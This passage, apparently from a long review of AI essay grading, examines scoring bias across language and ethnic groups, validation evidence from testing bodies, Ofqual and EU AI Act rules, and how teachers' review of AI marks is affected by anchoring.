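| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The number of training essays from each group doesn't seem to explain the offsets. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number (56 and 52) but have offsets in opposite directions, and Chinese speakers wrote the most but still have a negative offset.

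Gayed offers two explanations. Gemma may respond to features of writing that are associated with a writer's first language and that the rubric doesn't reward, which would be bias. Or the essays may differ in quality within a band. A medium essay can deserve anything from 2.5 to 3.5. If German speakers' medium essays are mostly 3.5s and Japanese speakers' are mostly 3s, an accurate grader should score the German speakers' essays higher.

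The table supports the second explanation more strongly than Gayed's division into European and East Asian languages suggests. Across the 11 languages, the offset correlates at 0.94 with the share of essays rated high. Hindi speakers, who wrote well, have a large positive offset, while Italian speakers, who did less well, have none, even though only Italian is a European language. Gemma could still be biased, since a grader that rewarded irrelevant habits of the more proficient groups would produce the same correlation.

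A rough calculation shows how large a gap an unbiased grader would produce. It assumes that the raters' scores in each language group follow a normal distribution fitted to the group's share of low, medium and high essays. A grader that reproduced those scores exactly would still show a gap between the European and East Asian groups within each band. A grader that gave true scores would show a larger gap, because human scores contain random error. The last column assumes that human scores have a reliability of 0.75 within each group.

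| Band | Gap that Gayed found | Expected if the grader reproduced human scores | Expected if the grader gave true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

On these assumptions, about half of the gap in the low and medium bands, and most of it in the high band, could arise without bias. This leaves 0.04 to 0.15 points unexplained. The unexplained part would be smaller if reliability were lower, and larger if the grader compressed its scores towards the middle.

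A smaller study that Gayed cites, by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), provides stronger evidence of bias. They tested a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 880 essays from the same collection, written by speakers of four languages. The model gave all four groups higher scores than the raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers (SMD +0.29). The SMD compares overall averages, so it depends much less on where essays fall within a band. If the model had been pulling scores towards the middle, it should also have marked down a strong group like the German speakers. But they had trained the model on other essays from the same collection, topics and language groups, so a different training set might give another result.

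If ETS released the exact scores, or trained raters rescored a sample of the essays, researchers could tell whether Gemma's offset reflects real differences in essay quality. Gayed recommends checking this before anyone corrects the offset, because removing a real difference would make the scores less accurate.

The errors matter whichever explanation is right. Of the essays that ETS's raters put in the high band, Gemma put 86% of the German speakers' there too, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. A university that used Gemma's grades and admitted only applicants in the high band would turn away nearly half of the Japanese speakers whom the raters had put there.

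### Conflicting results for Asian writers

E-rater scored mainland Chinese essays too high, while GPT-4o and Gemma appear to score some Asian groups too low. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater also tended to inflate the TOEFL essay scores of students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a BERT-based grader from a 2021 competition gave Asian Americans higher scores on a reading test than human graders did.

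In these studies, "Asian" covers groups as different as Asian American pupils, who were the strongest writers in Johnson and Zhang's sample, and graduate applicants in China writing in a foreign language. A grader that pulls scores towards the middle lowers a strong group's scores and raises a weak group's, so this one tendency could produce both results.

The measures differ too. The e-rater figures compare machine scores directly with human ones, while Gayed's offsets compare each language with the average for its band. A negative offset therefore doesn't mean that Gemma scored below the raters. Korean speakers could have an offset of −0.34 even if Gemma scored them higher than the raters did, as long as it overscored other speakers by more.

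The results probably also depend on the grader. E-rater gives credit for length and organisation whether or not the text is relevant, which would favour memorised passages. A language model might score such passages differently, but none of these studies tested that.

However, e-rater's results for the same group differ between tests. Compared with human raters, it scored essays from Taiwan too high on the TOEFL, about the same on the GRE issue task and too low on the GRE argument task. For mainland China, TOEFL Resources' *A Few More e-rater Notes* reports a gap of 0.25 standard deviations on the TOEFL and 0.60 on the GRE issue task. An exam board therefore can't assume that a grader that is fair to a group on one test will be fair to it on another.

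### French certification essays

*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* reports far less bias. The researchers built eight graders on CamemBERT, a French language model related to BERT, and added linguistic features to seven of them. They tested the graders on 27,683 essays from the TCF, a French test people take for purposes such as citizenship or immigration to Canada. Each essay had a level from A1 (beginner) to C2 (near-native).

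They used the three regression measures that Loukina and colleagues proposed, and found no bias by gender, task or the language candidates used most in daily life. They also found none in a separate set of 961 essays. At least nine people had rated each of these essays, so random error in the human scores should have had little effect.

Bias appeared only among the 791 essays on which two raters had disagreed by two levels. In that group, language explained up to 20% of the variance in one grader's squared errors and up to 15% of the variance in the difference between machine and human scores. The essay's task explained up to 13%. The paper calls these effects small, but 20% would be large if it were real. In Loukina and colleagues' experiment, an artificial grader that scored people by country alone reached a similar figure on one of the measures.

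Chance may account for much of this result. The researchers trained ten versions of each grader and tested each version on about 79 of the 791 essays. If they grouped candidates by the eight language categories used to draw the sample, language would explain about 9% of the variance by chance alone. A high figure could also have turned up in any of 80 graders, and the task effects appeared in only one version in ten.

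The finding of no bias elsewhere is also uncertain. Seven of those eight language categories were English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Kabyle, Portuguese and Russian, and the eighth combined all other languages. If the fairness check used these categories, it grouped Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers with speakers of well over a hundred other languages and could have missed an offset like Gemma's.

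Measures based on explained variance can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a grader scores a group that makes up 5% of candidates 0.3 standard deviations too low on average, three times the usual limit, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. Group membership would explain only about 1.2% of the variance in its errors.

However, the French sample has an advantage over the TOEFL collection because it was drawn to balance both levels and languages. If the levels were balanced within each language, the groups would be about equally proficient, and the sample would mostly avoid the false gaps that affect the TOEFL study. The two sets of results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

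### English learners in a California science test

In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how a grader can widen an existing gap in its training data. They used short answers from California's science test for 13- and 14-year-olds, which people had scored 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers and rarely got a 2.

Training minimises the average error over all the answers, so each group affects the result in proportion to its size. If nearly all the answers that earned a 2 are in fluent English, a grader can learn to treat fluent phrasing as part of a correct answer. It will then miss some correct answers by English learners and give some fluent but incomplete answers a 2. Wang and colleagues measured the effect like this:

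bias amplification = (gap in the machine's scores) − (gap in the human scores)

Each gap is the percentage of other pupils who get a 2 minus the percentage of English learners who do. Suppose human graders give a 2 to 20% of other pupils and 5% of English learners, and the machine gives it to 20% and 4%. The gap grows from 15 percentage points to 16, so the amplification is 1 percentage point.

The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each and fine-tuned BERT on 1% of the training answers, to imitate a test with little data. That is about 1,400 answers per question, of which perhaps 5 to 26 were by English learners who scored 2. BERT widened the gap on every question, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

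This small increase could still matter because only about 2% to 12% of English learners earned a 2, the top score, on these questions. If the whole increase came from learners who deserved a 2 but didn't get it, it would equal somewhere between a tenth and a half of the group's top scores.

Fluent phrasing may not be the only cause. A grader that always picks the most likely score can widen a gap between groups even if phrasing doesn't affect its scores. Suppose 40% of vague answers of a certain kind deserve a 2, but a lower score is more likely. The grader gives none of them a 2, which lowers English learners' scores more than other students' if English learners write more of these answers.

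As a remedy, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o take the content of correct answers by other pupils and rewrite it in the style of real answers by English learners. A second model discarded the rewrites that didn't look like pupils' work. The researchers added 20 of the remaining answers to the training set, and for comparison tried adding 20 real answers by English learners with a 2. The table gives the amplification in percentage points:

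| Question | Nothing added | 20 rewritten answers | 20 real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

The rewritten answers helped on four of the five questions and did about as well as real ones. Copying or paraphrasing the few existing answers helped much less. However, results varied a lot between training runs. On question 5, the standard deviation across ten runs was about one point both with and without the rewritten answers.

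Overall accuracy hardly changed. But about 86% of the answers came from pupils who weren't English learners, so overall accuracy can't show whether the extra 2s went to the English learners who deserved them. Twenty new examples that all pair learners' phrasing with a 2 might train the grader to give 2s for the phrasing. Researchers would have to check accuracy for English learners separately to find out. They would also need to repeat the study on a test where data really are scarce, since a grader trained on all 140,000 available answers might not widen the gap.

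Badola and colleagues tried a similar remedy on the school essays. They prompted GPT-4 and GPT-4o with essays by pupils from one ethnic group, asked the models to guess the group, and had them write new essays in the same style. Adding these essays for every group except white pupils lowered the SMDs from around 0.15 to between −0.02 and 0.09. Badola and colleagues count this as less bias, but white pupils' SMD fell as well, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups' SMDs went from 0.03 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The new essays seem to have corrected the grader's tendency to score all groups too high, without bringing the groups any closer together. The essays worked about as well when the model had guessed the wrong group, which also suggests that capturing a group's style wasn't what helped.

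Wang and colleagues' remedy depends on separating content from language, so it wouldn't suit the bus essay, whose rubric includes credit for written English.

### Dialect, disability and names

Comparisons by ethnicity are weak evidence about dialect. Many African American pupils write their exams in standard English, so an AI grader could severely penalise those who write in dialect and still hardly change the group's average score. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a study of automated feedback, cites research showing that LLMs favour standard academic English. To measure how dialect affects scores, researchers could count dialect features in real essays and check whether the machine's scores fall further below human raters' scores as the count rises. The human raters would need to know the dialect and not penalise it themselves.

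In *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues (2016) compared human and automated scores for students with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. Such a comparison can show whether a machine adds to any penalty that human raters impose, but not whether the raters' penalty is fair.

Some disabilities are so rare that group averages won't reveal a grading problem. The French researchers found an essay whose writer had used "è" instead of "e" throughout. A French speaker could read it easily, but the automated graders misjudged it badly. The researchers suggest the writer may have struggled with the keyboard or had an undiagnosed eye condition. An exam board could catch cases like this by having a person read any essay with an unusual but consistent pattern of errors.

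Information about the pupil that isn't in the essay can also affect an AI grader's scores. *Marked Pedagogies* cites evidence that LLMs show bias in response to cues as small as a name. Warr tested related cues by giving ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of writing with different descriptions of the pupil. According to *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks from LLMs in education, scores tended to be lower when the description mentioned a low income or an under-performing school. They also depended on the order of the descriptions in a conversation, which suggests that the model was comparing pupils with one another.

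Schools can prevent much of this by removing names and descriptions and by grading each essay in a new conversation. Even then, the writing contains some information about its author. Badola and colleagues trained a small model to predict a pupil's ethnic group from the essay alone, and it was right about 52% of the time, compared with 44% for always predicting "white". Wang and colleagues could distinguish English learners' answers from other pupils' far more reliably, even among answers with the same score. Neither result shows that a grader uses this information.

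## AI grading in use: validation reports, rules and consequences

Once an AI grader is in use, teachers prepare pupils for it, colleges act on its scores, and experienced examiners may stop marking. Testing specialists disagree about whether such effects are relevant to validity.

### Do consequences belong to validity?

Messick thought the consequences of using scores bear on their validity, at least when a harmful effect comes from a fault in the measurement. Effects can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Suppose the state sends pupils with low scores on the bus essay to an extra writing course, and the course's teachers find that many of those who learned English late can already argue well. These pupils have wasted a term because of their scores, and the teachers' finding suggests that the grader scored them too low.

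The American testing specialist W. James Popham argued in 1997 that test makers and users should study the effects of testing but not treat them as part of validity. He took validity to mean the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. A state might do great harm by using accurate scores to cut the budgets of weak schools, but the scores would be just as accurate. Popham thought that calling these effects validity would confuse people about what the word means.

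Gregory Cizek, another American specialist, argued in 2012 that what a score means and whether its use is justified are different questions that need separate evidence. A score can have good effects and still be inaccurate, or be accurate and still do unjustified harm, so he saw no sensible way to combine the two questions in one verdict. Messick's defenders reply that people rarely interpret a score without some use in mind. To judge whether a 4 shows that a pupil argues well enough, for example, an examiner has to know what the score will be used for.

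For AI graders, the two camps disagree less than this suggests:

| Effect of the grader | Messick and the 2014 *Standards* | Popham and Cizek |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils pad their essays because padding raises scores | Evidence against validity | The inflated scores are a validity problem; the worse teaching is a separate objection to using the grader |
| Pupils take a course they don't need because the grader underscored them | Evidence against validity | The underscoring is a validity problem; the wasted term is a separate objection |
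| Teachers lose practice in marking | A matter of policy | An objection to using the grader |

Both camps want someone to investigate all three effects, but in practice they differ on who has to do it. If a company's validity report needs to cover only the accuracy of scores, the company can leave out effects on teaching, and there may be no evidence about them unless the state pays for a study. *What automarking means for language test validity and integrity*, from the English test IELTS, takes the broader view that validity involves evaluating the consequences of test use. IELTS uses human examiners for writing and competes with tests that rely on machines, so a demanding standard for automarking also suits its business.

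### What testing bodies publish

LanguageCert, a company that sells English tests, has a hybrid grader for its academic writing test. A fine-tuned BERT model turns each response into an embedding, other programs compute features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and a regression model predicts a score from the embedding and the features. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) compares the grader's scores with the final human scores of 2,394 candidates. Each candidate wrote an essay and a description of a graph or table, each marked out of 32.

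The rank correlation between human and machine totals was 0.87 on both tasks, above the target of 0.80. Only about 1.5% of scores differed by more than the company's quality-control threshold. These are the averages and ranges:

| | Task 1, human | Task 1, machine | Task 2, human | Task 2, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.10 | 17.65 | 18.03 | 17.66 |
| Standard deviation | 6.24 | 5.37 | 6.17 | 5.35 |
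| Lowest | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Highest | 32 | 28 | 32 | 27 |

The average human and machine scores are close, with an SMD of less than 0.10 on both tasks. But the machine's scores have a narrower range, by about as much as least-squares regression would predict. With a correlation of 0.87, its scores on Task 1 should have a standard deviation of 0.87 × 6.24 = 5.4. A candidate with 30 marks from the human examiners would get about 27 from the machine on average, although some of that drop would occur because the human mark was high by chance. If a university required 28 on the essay and used only the machine's score, nobody in this sample would have met the requirement.

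Large discrepancies were rare, but if the differences are roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that about a third of the machine's totals were more than 3 marks from the human total. Coniam and colleagues also point out that 1.5% is well below the usual rate of discrepancies between human examiners. That comparison favours the machine, because LanguageCert's final human scores average two ratings, which removes some of the examiners' random error. If each rating has an error variance of 1, the difference between two examiners has a variance of 2, while the difference between an equally noisy machine and the average of two examiners has a variance of only 1.5.

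They also fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the task and the harshness of the marker:

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = B − D − C − S − F_k

P_k is the probability of scoring k on one criterion. B is the candidate's ability, D the difficulty of the question, C the difficulty of the criterion, S the marker's severity, and F_k the difficulty of moving from a score of k − 1 to k. The machine's scores fitted the model acceptably, so the machine behaved much like a marker with stable severity. But the model can't show what the machine gives credit for. If both the machine and the examiners gave higher marks to long answers, the model would count the extra marks as ability.

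Coniam and colleagues present this study as the first of three phases and say that it is not a complete validation. The table compares it with the five areas of the 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, with fairness listed separately:

| Area | Evidence in the first phase | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the construct | A description of the designed features and the embeddings | Experiments on what the embeddings reward, since they usually carry more weight than the features |
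| Agreement with human raters | A comparison with final human scores | A comparison with several independent raters (planned for phase two) |
| Relations to independent measures | None | Correlations with other tests or university grades |
| Generalisability | Analysis across 22 writing prompts | Scores from the same candidates on another day |
| Use and consequences | None | Effects on admissions and on how candidates prepare |
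| Fairness | None | Comparisons between groups (planned for phase three) |

Groups with many weak writers need particular attention. During development, LanguageCert excluded responses with fewer than 85 different words as unsuitable for automated analysis, and a weak candidate could easily write 150 words without using 85 different ones. If one language group has more such candidates, its results depend more on how the company handles excluded responses.

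The Duolingo English Test relies more on machines. Its technical manual reports score reliability and correlations with TOEFL and IELTS scores. Williamson cites the test as a model of oversight in which experts monitor the statistics of machine-scored tasks instead of reviewing each response. Whole-test correlations are useful to a university that accepts any of these tests, but they are weak evidence about the writing grader, because good reading and listening tasks could produce a high correlation even if the grader were poor. To test the grader itself, Duolingo would have to correlate its writing scores alone with an independent measure of writing.

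ETS has published a wider range of evidence on e-rater, the grader it has used for the TOEFL, including its features, its errors for test takers from particular countries and its vulnerability to nonsense essays. But these studies span about two decades and cover different versions of e-rater, and some of them use the GRE. A university can't combine them into a validity argument for the TOEFL scores it receives this year. It would need a current report on one version of the grader, one test and one population.

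Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers on its state school tests in December 2023. The state planned for people to rescore about a quarter of the answers: those the engine scored with low confidence, those of a kind it didn't recognise, and a random sample. Only the random sample can show how accurate the engine is on answers that people would not otherwise rescore. A single agreement figure for the whole quarter would be misleading because it would include so many difficult answers. Texas would therefore need to report results for the random sample separately, for each question and each group of pupils.

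### Estonian exam essays

Estonia plans to hold its national exams on computers, starting with the basic school exam in 2027. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested whether LLMs could help mark the exam essays. They had GPT and Gemini models score 781 year 9 essays and 764 year 12 essays. The prompt included the official rubric but no marked essays, and the models gave a short reason with each score. Two people had already scored every essay on nine criteria, each from 0 to 3.

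Karjus and colleagues conclude that the machine scores were comparable to human ones and tended to fall within the human range. This is less impressive the further apart the raters were. One essay got 19 points out of 27 from one rater and 0 from the other (possibly a data error), so most possible scores would have fallen between them. If two raters' errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, both will score too high or both too low half the time, and even a perfect grader would then fall outside their range. A third rater no better than the first two would land between them only a third of the time.

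The essays came from a trial exam in spring 2024, and some pupils didn't take it seriously. A few wrote only the title, and others handed in a poem. The pupils also had no reason to tailor their essays to an AI grader. Karjus and colleagues tested for bias and for hidden instructions to the grader, which is more than many studies do, but pupils could behave differently in an exam that counts for university entry.

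Existing human marking has problems too. In the current year 12 exam, two people mark each essay independently, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third reading, up from 5.5% the year before. Pupils appealed 96 results, and 60% of the appeals raised the score. Karjus and colleagues take these figures as a sign of inconsistent marking. The appeals are weaker evidence than they look, because pupils appeal when they think a mark is wrong, and successful appeals amount to less than 1% of all essays.

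An LLM could replace one of the two raters. In 2024 this would have saved 7,672 readings, but the LLM might disagree with human raters more often than they disagree with each other, which would lead to more third readings. If third readings rose to 20%, people would still have done about 9,200 readings instead of 16,000, a saving of 42%. Before making this change, Estonia would have to find out whether the third reader tends to agree with the human rater or the LLM, and whether that differs between groups of pupils.

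### The Gothenburg dissertation

In *Fairness in the Age of Automation*, a University of Gothenburg dissertation due to be defended on 6 November 2026, Muñoz Sánchez reached a less favourable conclusion about automated language assessment. It mostly concerns essays by learners of Swedish. The graders assign each essay a level on the Common European Framework of Reference, the scale from A1 to C2 that many language tests use.

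The dissertation's five articles include two on which features of learners' language the models pick up and two on whether names in an essay affect the level it is given. For one of the studies on names, *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues (2024) took essays that contained a single personal name and replaced it with Swedish, Finnish, Anglo-American or Arabic names. The change had no apparent effect on a feature-based grader or on one built on a language model.

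Muñoz Sánchez concludes that the graders seem to rely on characteristics of learners' language rather than irrelevant ones, but are much too inaccurate for any high-stakes use. A grader can base its decisions on real signs of proficiency, such as word order, rather than on the names a writer chooses, and still be unable to tell B1 from B2. For a migrant who needs B1 for a residence permit, a wrong grade does the same damage whether or not bias caused it.

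The difference from the Estonian results probably has more to do with the graders than the languages. Karjus and colleagues used large commercial LLMs with a detailed rubric, while the Swedish name study tested graders trained to assign levels. The Swedish results on names don't carry over to a prompted LLM, since it may associate a name with far more than a grader trained on learners' essays does. The University of Gothenburg's *Is the Use of AI for Language Assessments Reliable Enough?* presents the result as evidence that automated language assessment still has significant shortcomings. That is true of the systems in the dissertation, but too broad a conclusion about every system in 2026.

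### The rules in England

Ofqual's bar on AI as the sole marker rests partly on its definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* gives as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". An AI grader isn't a person, so it would fail this requirement even if it never made a mistake. Greater accuracy can still strengthen the case for changing the rule.

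The rule does not specify how much a person has to do. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from an awarding body for vocational qualifications, requires assessors to review and critically evaluate the AI's output and holds them fully accountable for the final mark. But a teacher who looks at each essay for ten seconds and approves the machine's mark might appear to meet this requirement. Williamson lists possible arrangements ranging from a second human mark on every response to experts who only monitor statistics, and treats as unsettled which of them count as meaningful oversight.

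Williamson's paper for Ofqual, published in January 2026, concluded that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. Each qualification would need its own evidence, covering its candidates, constructs and types of question. E-rater's results for Taiwanese candidates differed between tests, which shows why this is reasonable. Schneider and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, would go further and have people mark a sample of answers to every new question, because an AI grader can do well on past questions and badly on the next one. They admit this would remove much of the saving.

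This doesn't rule out all use of AI. Ofqual particularly supports research into quality assurance, where people give the marks and AI identifies those that look wrong. A false alarm then leads to a second reading, and a missed error leaves the pupil no worse off than if there had been no AI check. Ofqual's chief regulator, Bauckham, told teachers in January 2026 that AI could free up their time but couldn't take over exam marking any time soon (*Ofqual boss*, 2026).

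On 16 July 2026 Ofqual published a revised approach to AI. The revision keeps the five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation, and gives more prominence to economic growth. Its aims include safe "AI driven innovation and growth" and proportionate regulation.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to their risk. It lists evaluating learning outcomes and deciding admissions as high-risk uses, so an AI grader for the bus essay would be high-risk. Its provider would have to manage risks, check the quality of training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it.

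Under the Act of 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and the member states backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for this category.

Karjus and colleagues infer that EU countries can't use fully automated grading in high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. That is a plausible reading of the duty of oversight, though the Act doesn't prohibit automated marking outright. The Act also exempts some systems that pose little risk, such as those that only detect departures from earlier patterns of human decisions and don't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. A program that flags unusually harsh examiners might qualify. So under the EU rules, as under Ofqual's, quality assurance could be the easiest place to start using AI.

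### Academic judgement in UK universities

British universities mostly set and mark their own exams, and a student who thinks a mark is wrong has limited ways to challenge it. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, can't consider matters of academic judgement, which it defines as those where an academic expert's opinion is essential.

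Students can't ask the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) to decide that an essay deserved 65 and not 58. In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that universities could lose this protection if they let AI mark, because it requires an expert to have looked at the work and formed a view. A student can ask the OIA whether anyone qualified decided on 58, since that is a question of fact.

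The OIA has already dealt with a related complaint, in which an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account than to a detection tool. Dickinson points out that this defence would change once AI was officially part of the process, because the marker's account would then include the use of AI.

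Dickinson's argument predicts how future cases will go, and it applies more strongly to some procedures than to others. If a lecturer reads an essay, chooses a mark and only then looks at the machine's, there is little doubt that an expert formed a view. If the lecturer sees the machine's mark first and approves it, a university might struggle to show that the decision was the lecturer's. Records could help, such as notes the lecturer made before seeing the machine's mark. The mark's accuracy matters little here, and a university could lose such a complaint even if the mark was correct.

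### Does human review correct the machine?

The rules all rely on people to catch the AI's errors. An experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, and described by Wonkhe, tested whether they do. The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work already marked 5 out of 10, which they had made sure was either too harsh or too generous. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI.

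Teachers corrected overly generous marks equally well whether they thought the marks came from an AI or a colleague. They corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them, and the remaining gap from the right mark was 22% larger. For example, if the right mark was 7 and teachers raised a colleague's 5 to 6 on average, they would have raised the AI's 5 to only 5.78, leaving a gap of 1.22 marks instead of 1.

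In this invented case, the AI label lowers the student's mark by 0.22, while showing the teacher any wrong mark first lowers it by up to a full mark. The 22% measures only the label's effect. To measure the other effect, researchers would need a group of teachers who saw no mark. Teachers with 200 essays to mark by a deadline may also behave differently from teachers marking one essay in an experiment, though they probably wouldn't correct more.

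Williamson warns of the same problem, which psychologists call anchoring, where people stay too close to the first number they see. Parallel marking avoids it because the person doesn't see the machine's mark, but it doesn't always reduce errors more than having a person review that mark. If the machine's mark is 1 too low, averaging it with the mark of a person who marks correctly leaves an error of 0.5. A reviewer who sees the machine's mark and moves it 60% of the way to the right one leaves an error of 0.4.

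The larger advantage of parallel marking is the evidence it produces. The board can see the full 1-mark difference, send the essay to a third reader and check whether such differences are more common for some groups. A reviewer who starts from the machine's mark records a difference of only 0.6, and one who approves that mark records none. The board's figures would then show excellent agreement between people and machine, and less careful checking would make the agreement look even better.

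Parallel marking also removes most of the saving, since a person still has to mark every essay it covers. Applying it to a random 10% of essays would keep most of the saving and still give the board unbiased figures on the machine's errors. This would correct few of the errors in the other 90%, so it suits a grader that earlier evidence has shown to be accurate.

### Effects on writing, teaching and trust

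Dickinson reports that students tend to be vehemently opposed when asked whether academics should use AI to mark, but thinks such questions leave out too much, such as whether a person is involved. Karjus and colleagues cite research by Leaton Gray and Popov in which people who took PTE Academic, an English test with fully automated scoring, valued its consistency but doubted that the system could capture nuance. They also cite studies that link students' trust in AI grades to transparency and consistency.

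These results measure perceived fairness, and students usually can't observe the unfairness that group comparisons are meant to detect. A pupil can't tell from one score whether the grader marks down everyone who shares her first language. Trust still matters, because a qualification is worth little if employers and pupils don't believe in it. Williamson notes that a system could satisfy experts and remain incomprehensible to the public.

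Most claims about how AI grading affects pupils' writing are still predictions. Williamson expects some pupils to learn whatever style the machine favours, whether bland or flowery, and asks how writing changes when no person will read it. Pupils could also change their style because of a rumour about the grader, even a false one.

A state could measure this by introducing machine marking in some districts a year before others and having people compare the essays without knowing where they came from:

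effect = (change in early districts) − (change in late districts)

Suppose the share of essays that reply to an objection with a stock phrase rises from 12% to 30% in districts that adopted the grader early, and from 12% to 16% in the others. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 14 percentage points. The state might welcome the change if raters also found that the replies had improved. But if the machine's scores had risen and the replies were no better, the scores would have become less valid since the grader was introduced.

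The effect on teachers could be slower and harder to reverse. Many examiners in England are practising teachers who take what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. Williamson expects that replacing them would reduce this expertise and leave fewer people able to step in if the AI failed during the exam season. The Texas education agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, compared with about 6,000 the year before. The effect of that reduction on teaching would need a separate study.

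Lower cost and faster results are also only predictions until someone measures the cost and time of the whole process. Williamson quotes Casabianca and colleagues' warning that an off-the-shelf LLM may save less than people hope, because validating its scores is slow and expensive. Validation also has to be paid for again whenever the model changes. An exam board that budgets only for marking will be tempted to save money on validation, which pupils and parents can't see.
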